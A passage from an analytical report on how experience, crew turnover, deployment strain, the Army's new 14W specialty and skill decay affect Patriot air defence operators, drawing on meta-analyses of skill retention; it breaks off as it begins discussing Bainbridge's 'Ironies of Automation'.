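The maintenance crews and the Patriot teams may differ because of what each had practised. Senior technicians regularly trace complex faults as part of their work, but a Patriot team can spend hundreds of hours together and hardly ever meet an aircraft whose signals contradict each other. If so, more time at the console will help with hard identifications only if it includes practice at them. However, Adelman and colleagues measured hours spent as a team, and a member's own years at the console might have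 a different effect.

Research on aircrews gives more support to the idea that experienced operators perform better. Horowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that measured the performance of US Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force crews by, for example, bombing accuracy, kills in instrumented air combat exercises, accident rates and scores in torpedo exercises. Career and recent flying hours both consistently predicted better performance. The torpedo studies are the closest to air defence because they covered the whole tactical team, including the sensor operators. However, the crews were mostly doing tasks they had practised, and bombing accuracy is weak evidence of how well they judge whether a target is hostile.

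### Ukrainian crews at Fort Sill

In early 2023 the US Army trained 65 Ukrainian soldiers on Patriot in ten weeks at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. Carberry reported from one of the final exercises in *Ukrainians a ‘Quick Study’ on Patriot System; U.S. Army Taking Notes*. At the time of the 2006 comparison, American operators needed eight or nine months to qualify, so the Ukrainian course looks like evidence that the longer training is unnecessary.

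The difference in teaching time is smaller than it looks. The American figure includes at least four months in a unit, and less than ten weeks of the enlisted course covered the air battle. The Ukrainian training had parallel courses in air battle operations, launcher operations and maintenance. If each soldier took only one of these, a future console operator could have had as much classroom and simulator time on the air battle as an American recruit. The 65 Ukrainian students had about 20 instructors and nearly as many interpreters.

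The students were also unusual. The Army described them as hand-picked and among the most educated Ukrainian soldiers. They had combat experience in air defence, and Ukrainian forces had long used systems such as the Soviet-designed S-300, which also fires guided missiles at aircraft. They already understood how to overlap the coverage of several batteries and layer defences against different threats. They soon began designing their own training scenarios around Russian tactics, and they changed some of the crew positions.

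The Ukrainian course is hard to use as an argument against experience, because its ten weeks added to what these soldiers had already learned elsewhere. A senior leader at Fort Sill concluded that someone with a solid foundation in missile defence can move from one system to another without much difficulty, and suggested that the US Army might therefore train its own people faster as it modernises. That is reasonable for soldiers who already know one system and are learning its replacement. New recruits have no such foundation, and the course is not evidence that ten weeks would be enough for them. It is also impossible to separate the effect of experience from that of aptitude or motivation in this case, because the students had all three.

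The evidence that the course worked is also limited. Reporters were not allowed to speak to the Ukrainians, so the favourable assessments came from the American side, before these soldiers had used Patriot in combat. Ukrainian crews have since fought with Patriot, but successful interceptions would not show how well they distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

Some of the Ukrainians' earlier experience probably transferred better than the rest. The same Fort Sill leader said that Patriot gives operators more help in deciding when and how to engage than the Ukrainians were used to, and that they may have had to work out much more by hand on their older systems. That background might help them notice when the computer's answer looks wrong, because they know roughly what it should be. But they would have had to use Patriot itself to learn its particular faults, such as the conditions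 in which it mistakes a returning jet for a missile.

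## Why do crews turn over, and what happens when they do?

An operator's experience helps a battery only while that operator stays at the console. Hawley blamed routine personnel practices for moving US operators on before they were truly proficient. Most of those practices exist to fill posts and build careers across a whole army, so a soldier can be reassigned without anyone considering the effect on the crew.

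### Ways off the console

Reassignment is the most common reason crews turn over. Soldiers move between bases every few years, and within a battalion they also move between the control station, the launchers and the headquarters. When an operator transfers to another Patriot battalion, the Army has as many skilled operators as before, but a crew is broken up and the old unit loses what that person knew about its equipment and airspace. American air traffic controllers have to repeat their apprenticeship when they change centres, which suggests that much of this kind of skill is local.

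Promotion removes people from crews because they are good at the job. The sergeants who normally serve as assistants usually go on to run a platoon. A sergeant with exceptional knowledge of Patriot may instead leave for the long warrant officer course and may not return to a crew.

In a US crew, a lieutenant usually makes the decision to fire, and the career system treats that role as a first job. Lieutenants normally become captains after about four years and move on towards commanding a battery or working on a staff. Qualifying takes about eight months, so a lieutenant can run a crew for a little over three years at most. Few will come near that, because they also have to do other junior officers' jobs in those years, such as leading a platoon.

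Enlistments end on a date known in advance. A US recruit needs almost a year, including basic training, to qualify as an assistant. A soldier on a four-year enlistment then has about three years left, and less time at the console if the battalion first assigns them to another job. In a conscript force such as Israel's, almost everyone leaves when their service ends.

Operators may also quit because they have deployed too often, or leave their crews to staff new battalions or teach at the school. The number who leave for these reasons depends on how heavily the Army uses the force. There are no public figures for how many leave for each reason.

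### Time away and time at home

The Pentagon tracks the burden on a unit with a "deploy-to-dwell" ratio, which compares time deployed with time at the home base. Gainey (2023), in *Regional Missile Defense Assets*, gave Congress the defence secretary's goal of three days at home for every day away. Major General Sean Gainey then oversaw air defence and artillery at Army headquarters. Officials also speak of a "red line" at two days at home for each day away. For a soldier returning from nine months abroad, the ratios work out as follows:

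| Time away : time at home | Months at home after nine months away | Share of time deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 1:3 (the goal) | 27 | 25% |
| 1:2 (the red line) | 18 | 33% |
| 1:1.8 (Patriot troops, 2019 data) | about 16 | 36% |
| 1:1 | 9 | 50% |

The 2019 figure comes from Army Times' *Army looks to ease burden on missile defense soldiers* (2020) and excludes units stationed in places such as South Korea. The Army then worked to improve the ratio, but demand from Europe and the Middle East undid most of the progress. In December 2023, Gainey testified that every Patriot unit was below the red line (Defense News, 2023). Six days later General James Rainey, the head of Army Futures Command, said that any air defender in the Army was running "sub one-to-one", which means less time at home than away. Gainey's testimony is stronger evidence, because Rainey was speaking about all air defenders and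 gave no data.

A unit can most easily take in new people, send others on courses and work through its gunnery programme while it is at home. The battalion that Hawley and Mares described allowed a newcomer 270 days for this training. If the battalion spent equal time deployed and at home, a soldier who joined on the day it returned and used all 270 days would finish just as it left again.

Longer deployments also disrupt these plans. Gainey told Congress that the Army had extended a significant number of Patriot deployments at least once. A Texas battalion that went to Poland in October 2023 learned the following February that it would stay three extra months, until about June, according to Stars and Stripes' *Poland stint lengthened for Army air defense unit from Texas* (2024). An extension probably keeps some crews together longer by postponing courses and postings, which may then come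 all at once when the unit returns.

Public figures became scarcer as the strain grew. In October 2024 the Army declined to release figures on air defenders' time at home, and a spokesperson said that publishing them would harm "readiness and safety" (Nieberg, 2024, *Army more than doubled soldiers re-assigned to its ‘most deployed formation’*).

In July 2025, General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, said that 14 of the Army's 15 Patriot battalions were available and that one had been in the Middle East for "close to 500 days", according to TWZ. Under the Pentagon's goal, 500 days away would call for more than four years at home. Mingus was describing a battalion, and individual soldiers may have come and gone during that time. Either the battalion was replacing crew members in a danger zone, or its crews had been away for well over a year.

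The war with Iran in 2026 added to the load. An opening statement at a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) listed the 1st Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery, a Patriot unit, among the forces then operating in the Middle East. Some crews had come from as far away as South Korea, according to Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026).

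By August, Lieutenant General John Rafferty, head of the Army's space and missile defence command, was describing a "huge strain on soldier readiness and unit readiness". "You've got less time to train, and prepare and test," Rafferty said in Breaking Defense's *Army selects air defense unit to prepare for Golden Dome mission* (2026). To save time, the Army was sending upgrades to deployed units instead of waiting for them to come home, so crews may have to learn new equipment while on alert. The unit that tested new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 had struggled even with a dedicated training period.

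None of these statements gives the ratio for 2026. In April, Gainey (2026) gave Congress no figure for time at home or retention in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Missile Defense and Missile Defeat Programs*. The 2019 ratio is therefore the most recent exact public figure for Patriot troops, and it predates the worst of the strain.

### Do overworked soldiers leave?

The official evidence up to 2024 doesn't show that repeated deployments drove operators out of the Army. At the December 2023 hearing, Gainey said that the largest air defence formation, the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, led comparable formations in retention and that all air defence units were meeting the Army's goals, Defense News reported. In a written statement that day, Gainey blamed recruiting and retention shortfalls for some of the pressure on air defenders, but he was referring to the Army as a whole.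 In October 2024, the head of the Army's Human Resources Command told reporters that retention was good and that "getting them in" was the hard part.

These statements give only limited reassurance because they came before the 500-day deployment and the war of 2026. Enlisted soldiers can't leave until their contracts end, so a very bad year may take several years to show up in the figures. *Small Wars Journal* called burnout a serious concern among air defenders in June 2026, but gave no numbers.

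Crews can also lose operators when retention is good. Army retention goals usually count re-enlistments, which leaves out the lieutenants who run the crews. A tactical control assistant who re-enlists and then becomes a platoon sergeant counts toward the goal, even though a crew has lost its most experienced member.

Total numbers can hide a similar loss. The Army had 7,479 air defence posts in October 2024 and 7,800 soldiers in the career field, according to Nieberg. The 7,800 included trainees and soldiers between assignments, so if those two groups totalled more than 321, some posts were empty. The Army was also moving soldiers in from overcrowded jobs such as cavalry scout. In the 2024 fiscal year, 173 soldiers switched to air defence voluntarily, up from 73 the year before. They help fill posts but start with little or no experience in the field.

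### New battalions need experienced people

The Army's main response to the strain is to add Patriot battalions. *Army to bolster Patriot fleet with additional battalions* (Lacdan, 2025) reported plans for up to four, including one to defend Guam. More battalions should eventually give each one more time at home, but staffing them is likely to take experienced operators away from existing crews in the short run.

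Major Peter Mitchell, an air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, argued that a new battalion needs not only privates but also sergeants, warrant officers and officers, who have to come from existing units and the air defence school. The school is already struggling to meet demand. In August 2025 the training brigade at Fort Sill began using both of its battalions, instead of one, for initial Patriot and other air defence courses. If the Army moves too many instructors to the new units, it will be less able to train their replacements.

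If the Army spread the experienced operators of 15 battalions evenly over 18 without producing any more of them, each battalion would have one-sixth fewer. The real loss should be smaller, because the Army has time to prepare. Mitchell expects the first of three new battalions no earlier than the 2029 fiscal year and the others in 2030 and 2031. But the experienced sergeants of 2029 must already be learning the job, during the years when the force has the least time to teach them.

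Breaking Defense reported that the Army had chosen an existing battalion-sized air defence unit to prepare for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States that is due to begin operating by mid-2028. Rafferty did not name the unit or say what system it operates. If it is a Patriot battalion, the other Patriot battalions will have to cover its overseas duties.

### The new 14W specialty

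In 2026 the Army also began to change how it divides work within air defence units. Enlisted Patriot soldiers have mostly specialised in either fire control (job code 14E) or launchers (14T). The launcher course normally lasts ten weeks, according to the U.S. Army's *14T MTT allows Soldiers to continue Army careers*, about half as long as the fire control course for future console operators.

Army Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026), citing an Army spokesman, reported that a new specialty, 14W, would merge two existing ones on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Army's other statements describe a smaller change. Its personnel message of 1 April, *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026), calls the new soldier a "systems repairer" and lists troubleshooting, repair and inspection as the duties. Colonel Angela Chipman, who runs the Army's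 retention division, told Task & Purpose that the two old specialties were "absolutely staying put" and would only become "slightly smaller".

The planned numbers fit Chipman's account better. The Army wants about 300 soldiers in the new job, including recruits. Even if none went elsewhere, each Patriot battalion would get about 20. That is far too few to replace all the fire control and launcher soldiers. For now, 14W is an additional specialty that draws people from the other two.

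The Army's stated reason is flexibility. The personnel message contrasts the new soldier with "disparate operator and maintainer skillsets", and Chipman spoke of a "Swiss Army knife" for air defence technology. The new repairers are to work on Patriot, on THAAD (a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes) and on several newer weapons against cruise missiles and drones. Each will know more systems than a Patriot specialist but have less time to learn any one of them.

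A Small Wars Journal article warned that merging the fire control and launcher jobs would mean "double the cognitive workload." Fire control is mostly computer work and launchers are mostly mechanical, so a soldier responsible for both would have to keep up two different skills. Crews fighting in the Middle East would also have little time for cross-training. The article assumed a full merger, so its warning about workload applies less to a plan that leaves most operators where they are.

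*Small Wars Journal* also compared the change with a merger of the drone operator and drone repairer jobs. That merger came after the equipment had become simpler. The Army had retired a larger drone that needed separate specialists, and one soldier could both fly and repair most of the small ones that units now use. Patriot still has a complex radar, a control station and launchers, and supervising its automation has not become simpler in the same way.

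If the new repairers take over much of the maintenance that fire control specialists also have to learn, the Army could give the specialists who remain at the console more training in the air battle, which would deepen their expertise. The announcements include no such commitment. The immediate effect is likely to be a small loss of experience, because the Army asked for volunteers up to the rank of sergeant first class, and any who come from fire control will take their experience with them.

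### The arithmetic of a two-year tour

This example uses round numbers, not Army data. A unit has 24 console operators. Each serves a 24-month tour and certifies at the end of the sixth month. Their tours are evenly staggered, so one operator leaves and one arrives every month.

At any time, six of the 24 operators are in their first six months, so a quarter are uncertified even though everyone certifies on schedule. The other 18 certified between zero and 18 months ago, with an average of nine months. How much skill they still have depends on how quickly it fades.

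An operator picked at random has an 18 in 24 chance, or 0.75, of having more than six months left. The chance that three operators picked at random will all still be there in six months is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 per cent.

That figure includes newcomers, who have the most time left. A crew of three certified operators is less stable because each has already served at least six months. Twelve of the 18 certified operators have more than six months left, so the chance that all three crew members do is two-thirds cubed, or about 30 per cent.

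| Period ahead | Three operators from the whole unit stay together | Three certified operators stay together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42% | 30% |
| 9 months | 24% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 4% |

A certified crew therefore has a one in eight chance of staying together through a nine-month deployment if the unit does nothing to prevent moves. Crews that break up usually lose one person at first. Over six months, a crew has a 44 per cent chance of losing one member, a 22 per cent chance of losing two and a 4 per cent chance of losing all three.

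Training delays increase the share of operators who are uncertified. If operators need nine months to certify because the unit has less time to train, nine of the 24 are uncertified at any moment, or 37.5 per cent. Each operator then gives the unit 15 months of certified service instead of 18, although the tour is the same length.

Real units differ from this example. Only two of the three people in a Patriot cabin fight the air battle, so the console team stays intact if those two stay. Two certified operators have a 44 per cent chance of staying together for six months. A commander can also put people with similar departure dates in the same crew or keep them in place for a deployment. The crew then lasts longer, but all its members may leave at about the same time.

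The example may also be too optimistic. In it, a quarter of operators are in their first six months, compared with just over half of the small group that Graves and colleagues questioned at Fort Bragg.

### Do intact crews do better?

These numbers matter more if a crew loses more than the skill of the person who leaves when its members change. It might, because two people who have worked together know how the other reports a track and what a hesitation means. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. Hawley and Mares report that the Navy concluded training aboard ship had to cover the team as well as the individual, because a crew's performance depends on more than its members' individual abilities. This supports training people in teams, but a unit can do that without keeping the same team together for years.

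Airlines provide some of the best-known evidence because they constantly pair pilots who have never met. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. Of the 15 accidents for which it knew how long the captain and first officer had been flying together, 11 happened on the pair's first day. The first day is only a quarter of a four-day trip, so this is far more than chance would suggest. Still, the sample is small, and new pairs may have differed from established ones in other ways, such as experience on the aircraft.

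A NASA simulator experiment from 1986 supports the same conclusion. Foushee and colleagues tested 20 airline crews, half of them rested and half at the end of a three-day trip. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the tired crews performed better, apparently because their members had just spent three days flying together. Both studies suggest that the greatest danger comes in a crew's first hours or days together, and neither provides much support for keeping the same people together for a year or more.

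The US Army faced a similar choice with helicopter pilots, whom it could assign to fixed pairs or mix from flight to flight. Grubb and colleagues (1995) found that training in crew coordination could match the benefit of fixed crews. Such training teaches pilots to state their intentions, confirm what they have heard and speak up when something looks wrong. Pilots can take these habits to their next crew, whereas familiarity with a partner is lost when that partner leaves. Helicopter and Patriot crews are similar in size and both depend on quick spoken exchanges, but pilots get immediate feedback from the aircraft, while Patriot operators often get none.

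Changing partners may even help. Gorman and Cooke (2011) trained three-person teams to operate a simulated drone, then brought them back some weeks later, either with the same teammates or in new combinations. They found benefits from mixing the teams after the break. A plausible reason is that people with new teammates have to say things an established team leaves unsaid, which gives them practice in adjusting to one another. This could help an air defence crew when a track doesn't fit the usual pattern and the crew's normal division of work doesn't suit the problem.

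The experiment by Adelman and colleagues gives some support to this view, since hours spent together helped Patriot teams only with routine identifications. If familiarity mainly makes practised routines smoother, breaking up a crew should harm its speed in an ordinary air battle more than its ability to catch computer errors. In the same experiment, training in communication did not improve the teams' results.

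Losing an experienced operator probably does more damage than breaking up a crew. In the drone experiment, everyone who joined a new team had already trained for the task, but when a Patriot operator finishes a tour, the replacement may come straight from school. The crew then loses its shared habits and much of its experience at once, and only the habits are likely to return after a few days of practice together. A battery therefore takes a much smaller risk when it swaps two veterans between crews than when it puts a new lieutenant beside a new assistant.

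## How fast do supervisory skills fade without practice?

Operators can lose skill even if they stay in the unit. In the example of the 24-operator unit, the certified operators passed their test nine months ago on average. If they have practised little since, they may be less skilled than their certificates indicate.

Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than a century, but mostly with tasks far simpler than an air battle. Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that retested trained Patriot operators after some months away from the console. Any estimate for air defence crews therefore has to rely on studies of other kinds of work.

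### Measuring the loss

In a typical experiment, people train until they reach a set standard, such as one run without errors, or for a fixed number of hours. They take a test at the end of training, go without practice for a while (the retention interval) and take the test again. The researcher then expresses the change as an effect size, usually called Cohen's d:

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

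Dividing the change in average score by the standard deviation puts typing speeds and missile hits on the same scale. A d of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation. According to Tatel's (2023) *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, someone who was average at the end of training would then drop to about the 16th percentile of the original group, and someone at the 90th percentile to about the 61st.

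The method tends to understate the loss because people relearn quickly. In the early 1900s, researchers who taught themselves to type or juggle and then stopped for years found that they had got worse but regained the skill in much less time than they had first needed to learn it. A retest that averages ten attempts therefore combines the first attempt with nine that benefit from relearning. In an air battle, the first attempt may be the one that matters. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, when people may still have been learning, but 122 came from longer gaps.

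An operator who suspects he is rusty may also stay as accurate as before by working more slowly. A test of accuracy alone would show no loss, although the delay could be fatal during a missile attack.

The two older explanations for why skills fade are that memory weakens with disuse and that later learning interferes with it. A more recent theory of disuse separates how well a skill is stored from how easily a person can retrieve it. This would explain the fast relearning, since a skill may be hard to retrieve after a long gap and still be largely intact.

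### The 1998 meta-analysis

The best-known estimate comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which the psychologist Winfred Arthur and three colleagues published in 1998. They collected 189 data points from 53 studies. Tatel reprints the average loss at each interval for 178 of them:

| Time without practice | Data points | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
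| Less than 1 day | 3 | none |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The average loss of skill did not rise steadily with time away from practice. It was larger within a week than after one to three months. Skills don't usually improve without practice, so the likely reason is that each row of the table contains a different mix of tasks. Half of the data points come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. Summaries of this work often make the decline look steady because they give only the figures for the shortest and longest gaps, which are almost no loss within a day and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year (slightly more than the table's figure).

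To test how much the mix of tasks matters, Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but included only skills that involve a physical action. This excluded tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. The loss of accuracy in the first week shrank from 1.01 standard deviations to 0.13. After more than a year it was 2.51, though this figure rests on seven data points. The large early losses in the 1998 data are therefore probably a poor basis for estimating how fast people lose skill at operating equipment, and the long-term losses could be worse than the original table shows.

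The 1998 analysis also compared types of task, averaging over all the intervals:

- Cognitive tasks, which depend on perception, problem-solving and decisions, lost 1.15 standard deviations. Physical tasks lost 0.75.
- Accuracy fell by 1.02 and speed by 0.33.
- Open-looped tasks, which have no fixed end and need constant adjustment, lost 1.04. Closed-looped tasks, which follow a set sequence, lost 0.71.
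- Artificial laboratory tasks lost 0.98 and natural ones 0.93, which is hardly a difference.

In the first three comparisons, most of an air defence operator's hard decisions depend on the kind of skill that fades faster. Identifying a track is cognitive work, it has to be accurate, and the situation keeps changing. Bringing a launcher from standby to ready is closer to a closed-looped physical task. An operator back from a long break might therefore work the switches almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes about what is on the screen. A supervisor who watched only the switch work could easily miss those mistakes.

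The comparison of open- and closed-looped tasks is the least reliable of these. Its result contradicted most earlier research, and Arthur and his co-authors suspected that this was because most of the open-looped tasks in their data were also cognitive.

### What later reviews changed

Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, examined only workplace-relevant training and found a smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results. Loss was minimal within a day and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 over longer gaps, with no clear linear relationship to their length. No gap exceeded 180 days. Skills decayed most on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and little physical work, which again resemble console work. But this time skills lasted better on open-looped tasks than on closed-looped ones, and declined only modestly on complex tasks.

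The largest review, Tatel and Ackerman (2025), *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports. It treated time without practice as a continuous variable instead of grouping it into unequal intervals. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each additional month without regular use. Speed and combined speed-accuracy scores fell by 0.06 standard deviations per month.

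These monthly figures look small, but they add up. Tatel and Ackerman compared them with how much people had gained from training in the first place. Half of the gain in accuracy had gone after about six and a half months, half of the gain in combined scores after 11 months, and half of the gain in speed after 13. Tatel's earlier thesis gives the share of the gain that remains at each point:

| Months without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Combined scores |
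|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 9 | 36% | 62% | 54% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |

If the certified operators in the example had not practised since their test, the average one would have kept about a third of the accuracy gained in training and somewhat more than half of the speed. Real operators do practise, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The combined scores come mostly from medical and dental tasks, so they are a poor guide to the separate accuracy and speed scores.

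Results also differ greatly between studies. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the real variation in loss of accuracy and 5 per cent of the variation in loss of speed. Knowing that an operator last practised six months ago is therefore of little use to a commander who does not also know what the operator practised, how well they had learned it and whether they have used any of it since.

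In Tatel's data, people lost accuracy more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, when they had occasional chances to perform the task during the gap, including earlier retention tests. They also retained their performance better on real-world tasks than on artificial ones, and tended to retain it better on complex tasks than on simple ones. Because the real-world tasks were usually more complex, Tatel could not tell which difference mattered.

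The estimates could be too low or too high. Relearning during the retest makes the losses look too small. But accuracy loss grew 0.09 standard deviations a month more slowly in unpublished studies than in published ones. That difference is larger than the average monthly loss, so published studies may exaggerate how steadily accuracy declines.

### A curve with a half-life

Tatel and Ackerman's straight line can't be right for ever. It implies that after about 16 months people would be less accurate than before they were trained. A more natural shape is a loss that is fast at first and then levels off:

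loss = A(1 − e^(−mt))

Here t is the number of days without practice, A is the loss the person would eventually reach, and m sets how fast the loss grows. On the first day t is zero, e^(−mt) equals one, and there is no loss. As the days pass, e^(−mt) shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches A. The half-life is the time the loss takes to reach half of A, and it equals 0.693 ÷ m.

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted this curve to the trend in the 1998 meta-analysis. The half-life came out near 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones, which correspond to values of m of about 0.0144 and 0.0065 a day. For a cognitive skill after 90 days, the sum is 1 − e^(−0.0144 × 90) = 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Other intervals work the same way:

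| Days without practice | Share of eventual cognitive loss | Share of eventual physical loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35% | 18% |
| 90 | 73% | 44% |
| 180 | 93% | 69% |
| 270 | 98% | 83% |

These percentages are shares of the eventual loss, not of the skill. Suppose an operator correctly identifies 90 of 100 test tracks at the end of training and would eventually fall to 70, a loss of 20 tracks. After 90 days the operator has lost 73 per cent of those 20, or about 15, and still gets 75 right. The half-life measures how fast the loss occurs, not its size, so an operator with the same half-life but an eventual loss of only five tracks would still get 86 right.

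The fit is also a secondary analysis of old data. Krakauer needed a decay rate for a mathematical model of how tools such as satellite navigation and language models affect their users' abilities, and took it from the published summary trend instead of the individual studies. The smooth curve misses the large early loss in the 1998 table, where the average loss within a week was already about 80 per cent of the loss after more than a year. With a half-life of 48 days, only about 10 per cent of the eventual loss should occur in the first week.

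The difference between the two half-lives is even less certain. Tatel points out that the earlier meta-analyses compared the overall loss between task types and did not examine how each type changed over time. Cognitive tasks could show a larger average loss because they fade faster (a larger m) or because they end up losing more (a larger A). An average across all intervals can't separate these explanations.

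Tatel also tried curves on the newer data, but they fitted speed and combined scores no better than a straight line. A curve fitted the accuracy scores better, but it implied that people would at some point improve without practice, so Tatel kept the straight line.

The shape of the decay curve matters when a unit plans refresher training. If Krakauer's curve is roughly right, nearly all the cognitive loss occurs in the first six months without practice, so waiting another six makes little difference. On Tatel and Ackerman's line, operators lose about as much in the second six months as in the first. Both imply that with a yearly refresher and no practice in between, operators would be well below their best for much of the year.

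### A simulated naval battle

The experiment closest to air defence work used a computer simulation of modern naval warfare, which the US Naval Academy has also used for training. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) taught 192 paid volunteers from two American universities to play it. Players commanded ships, aircraft and submarines, used radar and sonar, and handled several threats at once. They gained points for destroying enemy forces and completing goals, and lost points when friendly or neutral forces were destroyed. The maximum score was 100, and scores could fall below −100.

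Both groups trained for about ten hours, one over two weeks and the other over one week. After eight weeks without playing, everyone repeated the last training mission with no warm-up.

The group with spaced training lost almost nothing, scoring 20 at the end of training and 19 after the break. The group with compressed training fell from about 16 to 11, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is still a small loss compared with the 1998 averages. Both groups also relearned quickly. By the end of that week, after four more one-hour practice sessions, they did better on the mission than they had before the break.

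Straight after the retest, the volunteers also played a new mission with unfamiliar equipment, an enemy fleet with a new kind of defence, and two simultaneous attacks on their own fleet. Both groups averaged about −14, and the benefit of spaced training disappeared. The low scores don't measure decay, because nobody had played this mission before the break and it was harder than the others. But they do show that a training schedule can preserve a practised routine without making people better at handling unexpected situations.

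Refresher videos had the opposite effect. During the eight weeks, some volunteers watched a weekly ten-minute video that showed a player doing something badly, explained the mistake and then showed it done well. The videos made no measurable difference to the familiar mission. On the new one, volunteers who had to watch them averaged about −10, compared with −17 for those who watched none, and they kept an advantage when they repeated the mission later that week. This is plausibly because the explanations taught them why a tactic worked, which is more useful in a new situation than in a familiar one.

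The researchers had also offered the videos to another 76 people who could choose whether to watch. Only 22 did, despite cash prizes for the best scores after the break. Those 22 were more confident and more interested in mastering the game than the people who did not watch, but not measurably more able.

People's scores at the end of training, the kind of score that certification relies on, only weakly predicted their scores eight weeks later. The correlation was 0.27, so the first score explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the second. For the new mission, it explained 2 per cent. The link looks weak partly because of noise, since a single 25-minute battle is a rough measure of ability. Still, the finding supports a warning in the National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, that someone who meets a high standard at the end of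 training may fall short of it months later.

Unlike a Patriot crew, the players gave the orders themselves. The scoring also combined every kind of success and failure, so it can't show whether players became more likely to fire on their own side.

### Refreshers for control-room operators

Process control, such as running a chemical plant from a control room, is closer to supervisory control because automatic equipment does most of the work. Kluge and Frank ran two experiments, with 68 people each, comparing several kinds of refresher session for the start-up procedure of a simulated plant.

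In one of the experiments, some participants practised the procedure again and others demonstrated it as they would in a test. Both helped people retain the skill, though the demonstration took more mental effort. This agrees with Tatel's finding that people who had taken an earlier retention test tended to lose accuracy more slowly. A unit that regularly tests its operators may therefore maintain their skill as well as measure it.

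A start-up procedure is a fixed sequence that the operator knows in advance, so the result applies most directly to tasks such as preparing the launchers or working through an identification checklist. It is weaker evidence that the same refresher would help an operator who meets a fault for the first time, especially since the naval experiment found that different methods helped with familiar and unfamiliar missions.

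### How well do these results apply to Patriot crews?

Operators may keep their skills longer than the volunteers in the naval experiment did, mainly because they have had much more training. Even a newly qualified tactical control assistant may have had several hundred hours of relevant training, compared with the volunteers' ten. A review of retention research by MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, describes one experiment that tested people at intervals of up to two years. They retained the task extremely well, and their performance dropped only after the 14th month. Retention depended on how proficient they had been at the start, but not on whether their training had been formal or informal. In another experiment from the review, which involved 126 students, enough initial training could outweigh any benefit from later rehearsal.

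Evidence is mixed on whether practising beyond the point of proficiency improves retention. A 1992 meta-analysis found a moderate improvement. The 1998 meta-analysis found little sign of one, but 87 per cent of its studies lacked the information needed to judge.

If initial proficiency protects a skill, experienced operators should cope with a long gap much better than recent graduates. A veteran returning to a battery after a six-month staff job may need only a few days at the simulator. A lieutenant who certified in the minimum time and then spent six months running a launcher platoon would probably need much longer.

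Other differences suggest faster loss. Tatel and Ackerman's review covers only skills that involve a physical action, and an operator's most important task may be deciding not to press a switch. The 1998 data suggest that the cognitive part of that decision is the most easily lost. Volunteers in an experiment also know that a test is about to begin, whereas a crew, perhaps ten hours into a shift, has to notice for itself that an ordinary-looking track needs attention.

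Military studies fill little of this gap. Tatel's collection contained 66 accuracy results from military and transport tasks, about 8 per cent of the total. These skills faded more slowly than artificial laboratory ones, but at about the same rate as other real-world skills. Tatel also cites 1999 research on weapon crews, whose knowledge of how to work a tank's gunner position or missile launcher declined without practice. Simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it, which is less encouraging than the quick recovery in the naval simulation. Arthur and colleagues describe a study of US Navy sailors who had mastered a basic electronics course. Those with higher ability remembered more after 18 to 34 days.

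This evidence does not establish how fast Patriot operators lose supervisory skills. Until someone retests the same operators at known intervals, a half-life of 48 days is at best a reason to start testing within the first two or three months.

Such a test would also have to define what counts as time without practice. Months of routine monitoring on deployment keep some skills fresh but may include no practice at catching the computer's mistakes, and a log of console hours alone would not reveal that gap. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that rules for American nuclear reactor operators address this gap by requiring yearly practice of specified abnormal events in addition to regular shifts.

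## Does working with automation itself erode the skill?

To practise catching the computer's mistakes, an operator has to see a track that the computer may have labelled wrongly, decide what it is, and later find out whether the decision was right. This doesn't happen on most shifts, so time on duty is a poor measure of how much practice an operator has had.

Suppose an operator works a 12-hour shift every other day for nine months, or about 1,620 hours, and an ambiguous track appears on one shift in ten. The operator would make only 13 or 14 difficult identifications in that time. The crews that Graves and colleagues watched in training faced one or two real decisions a day, so they could reach the same number in about two weeks.

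Operators still learn on duty what the local air traffic looks like, which radio links tend to fail and how the neighbouring batteries report. But the job can consist of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom", so most of what they learn is about normal conditions. Working with automation may also weaken skills they already had or teach them habits that hinder them.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic version of this worry comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants that people run from a control room, with some examples from aircraft. The argument goes like this:

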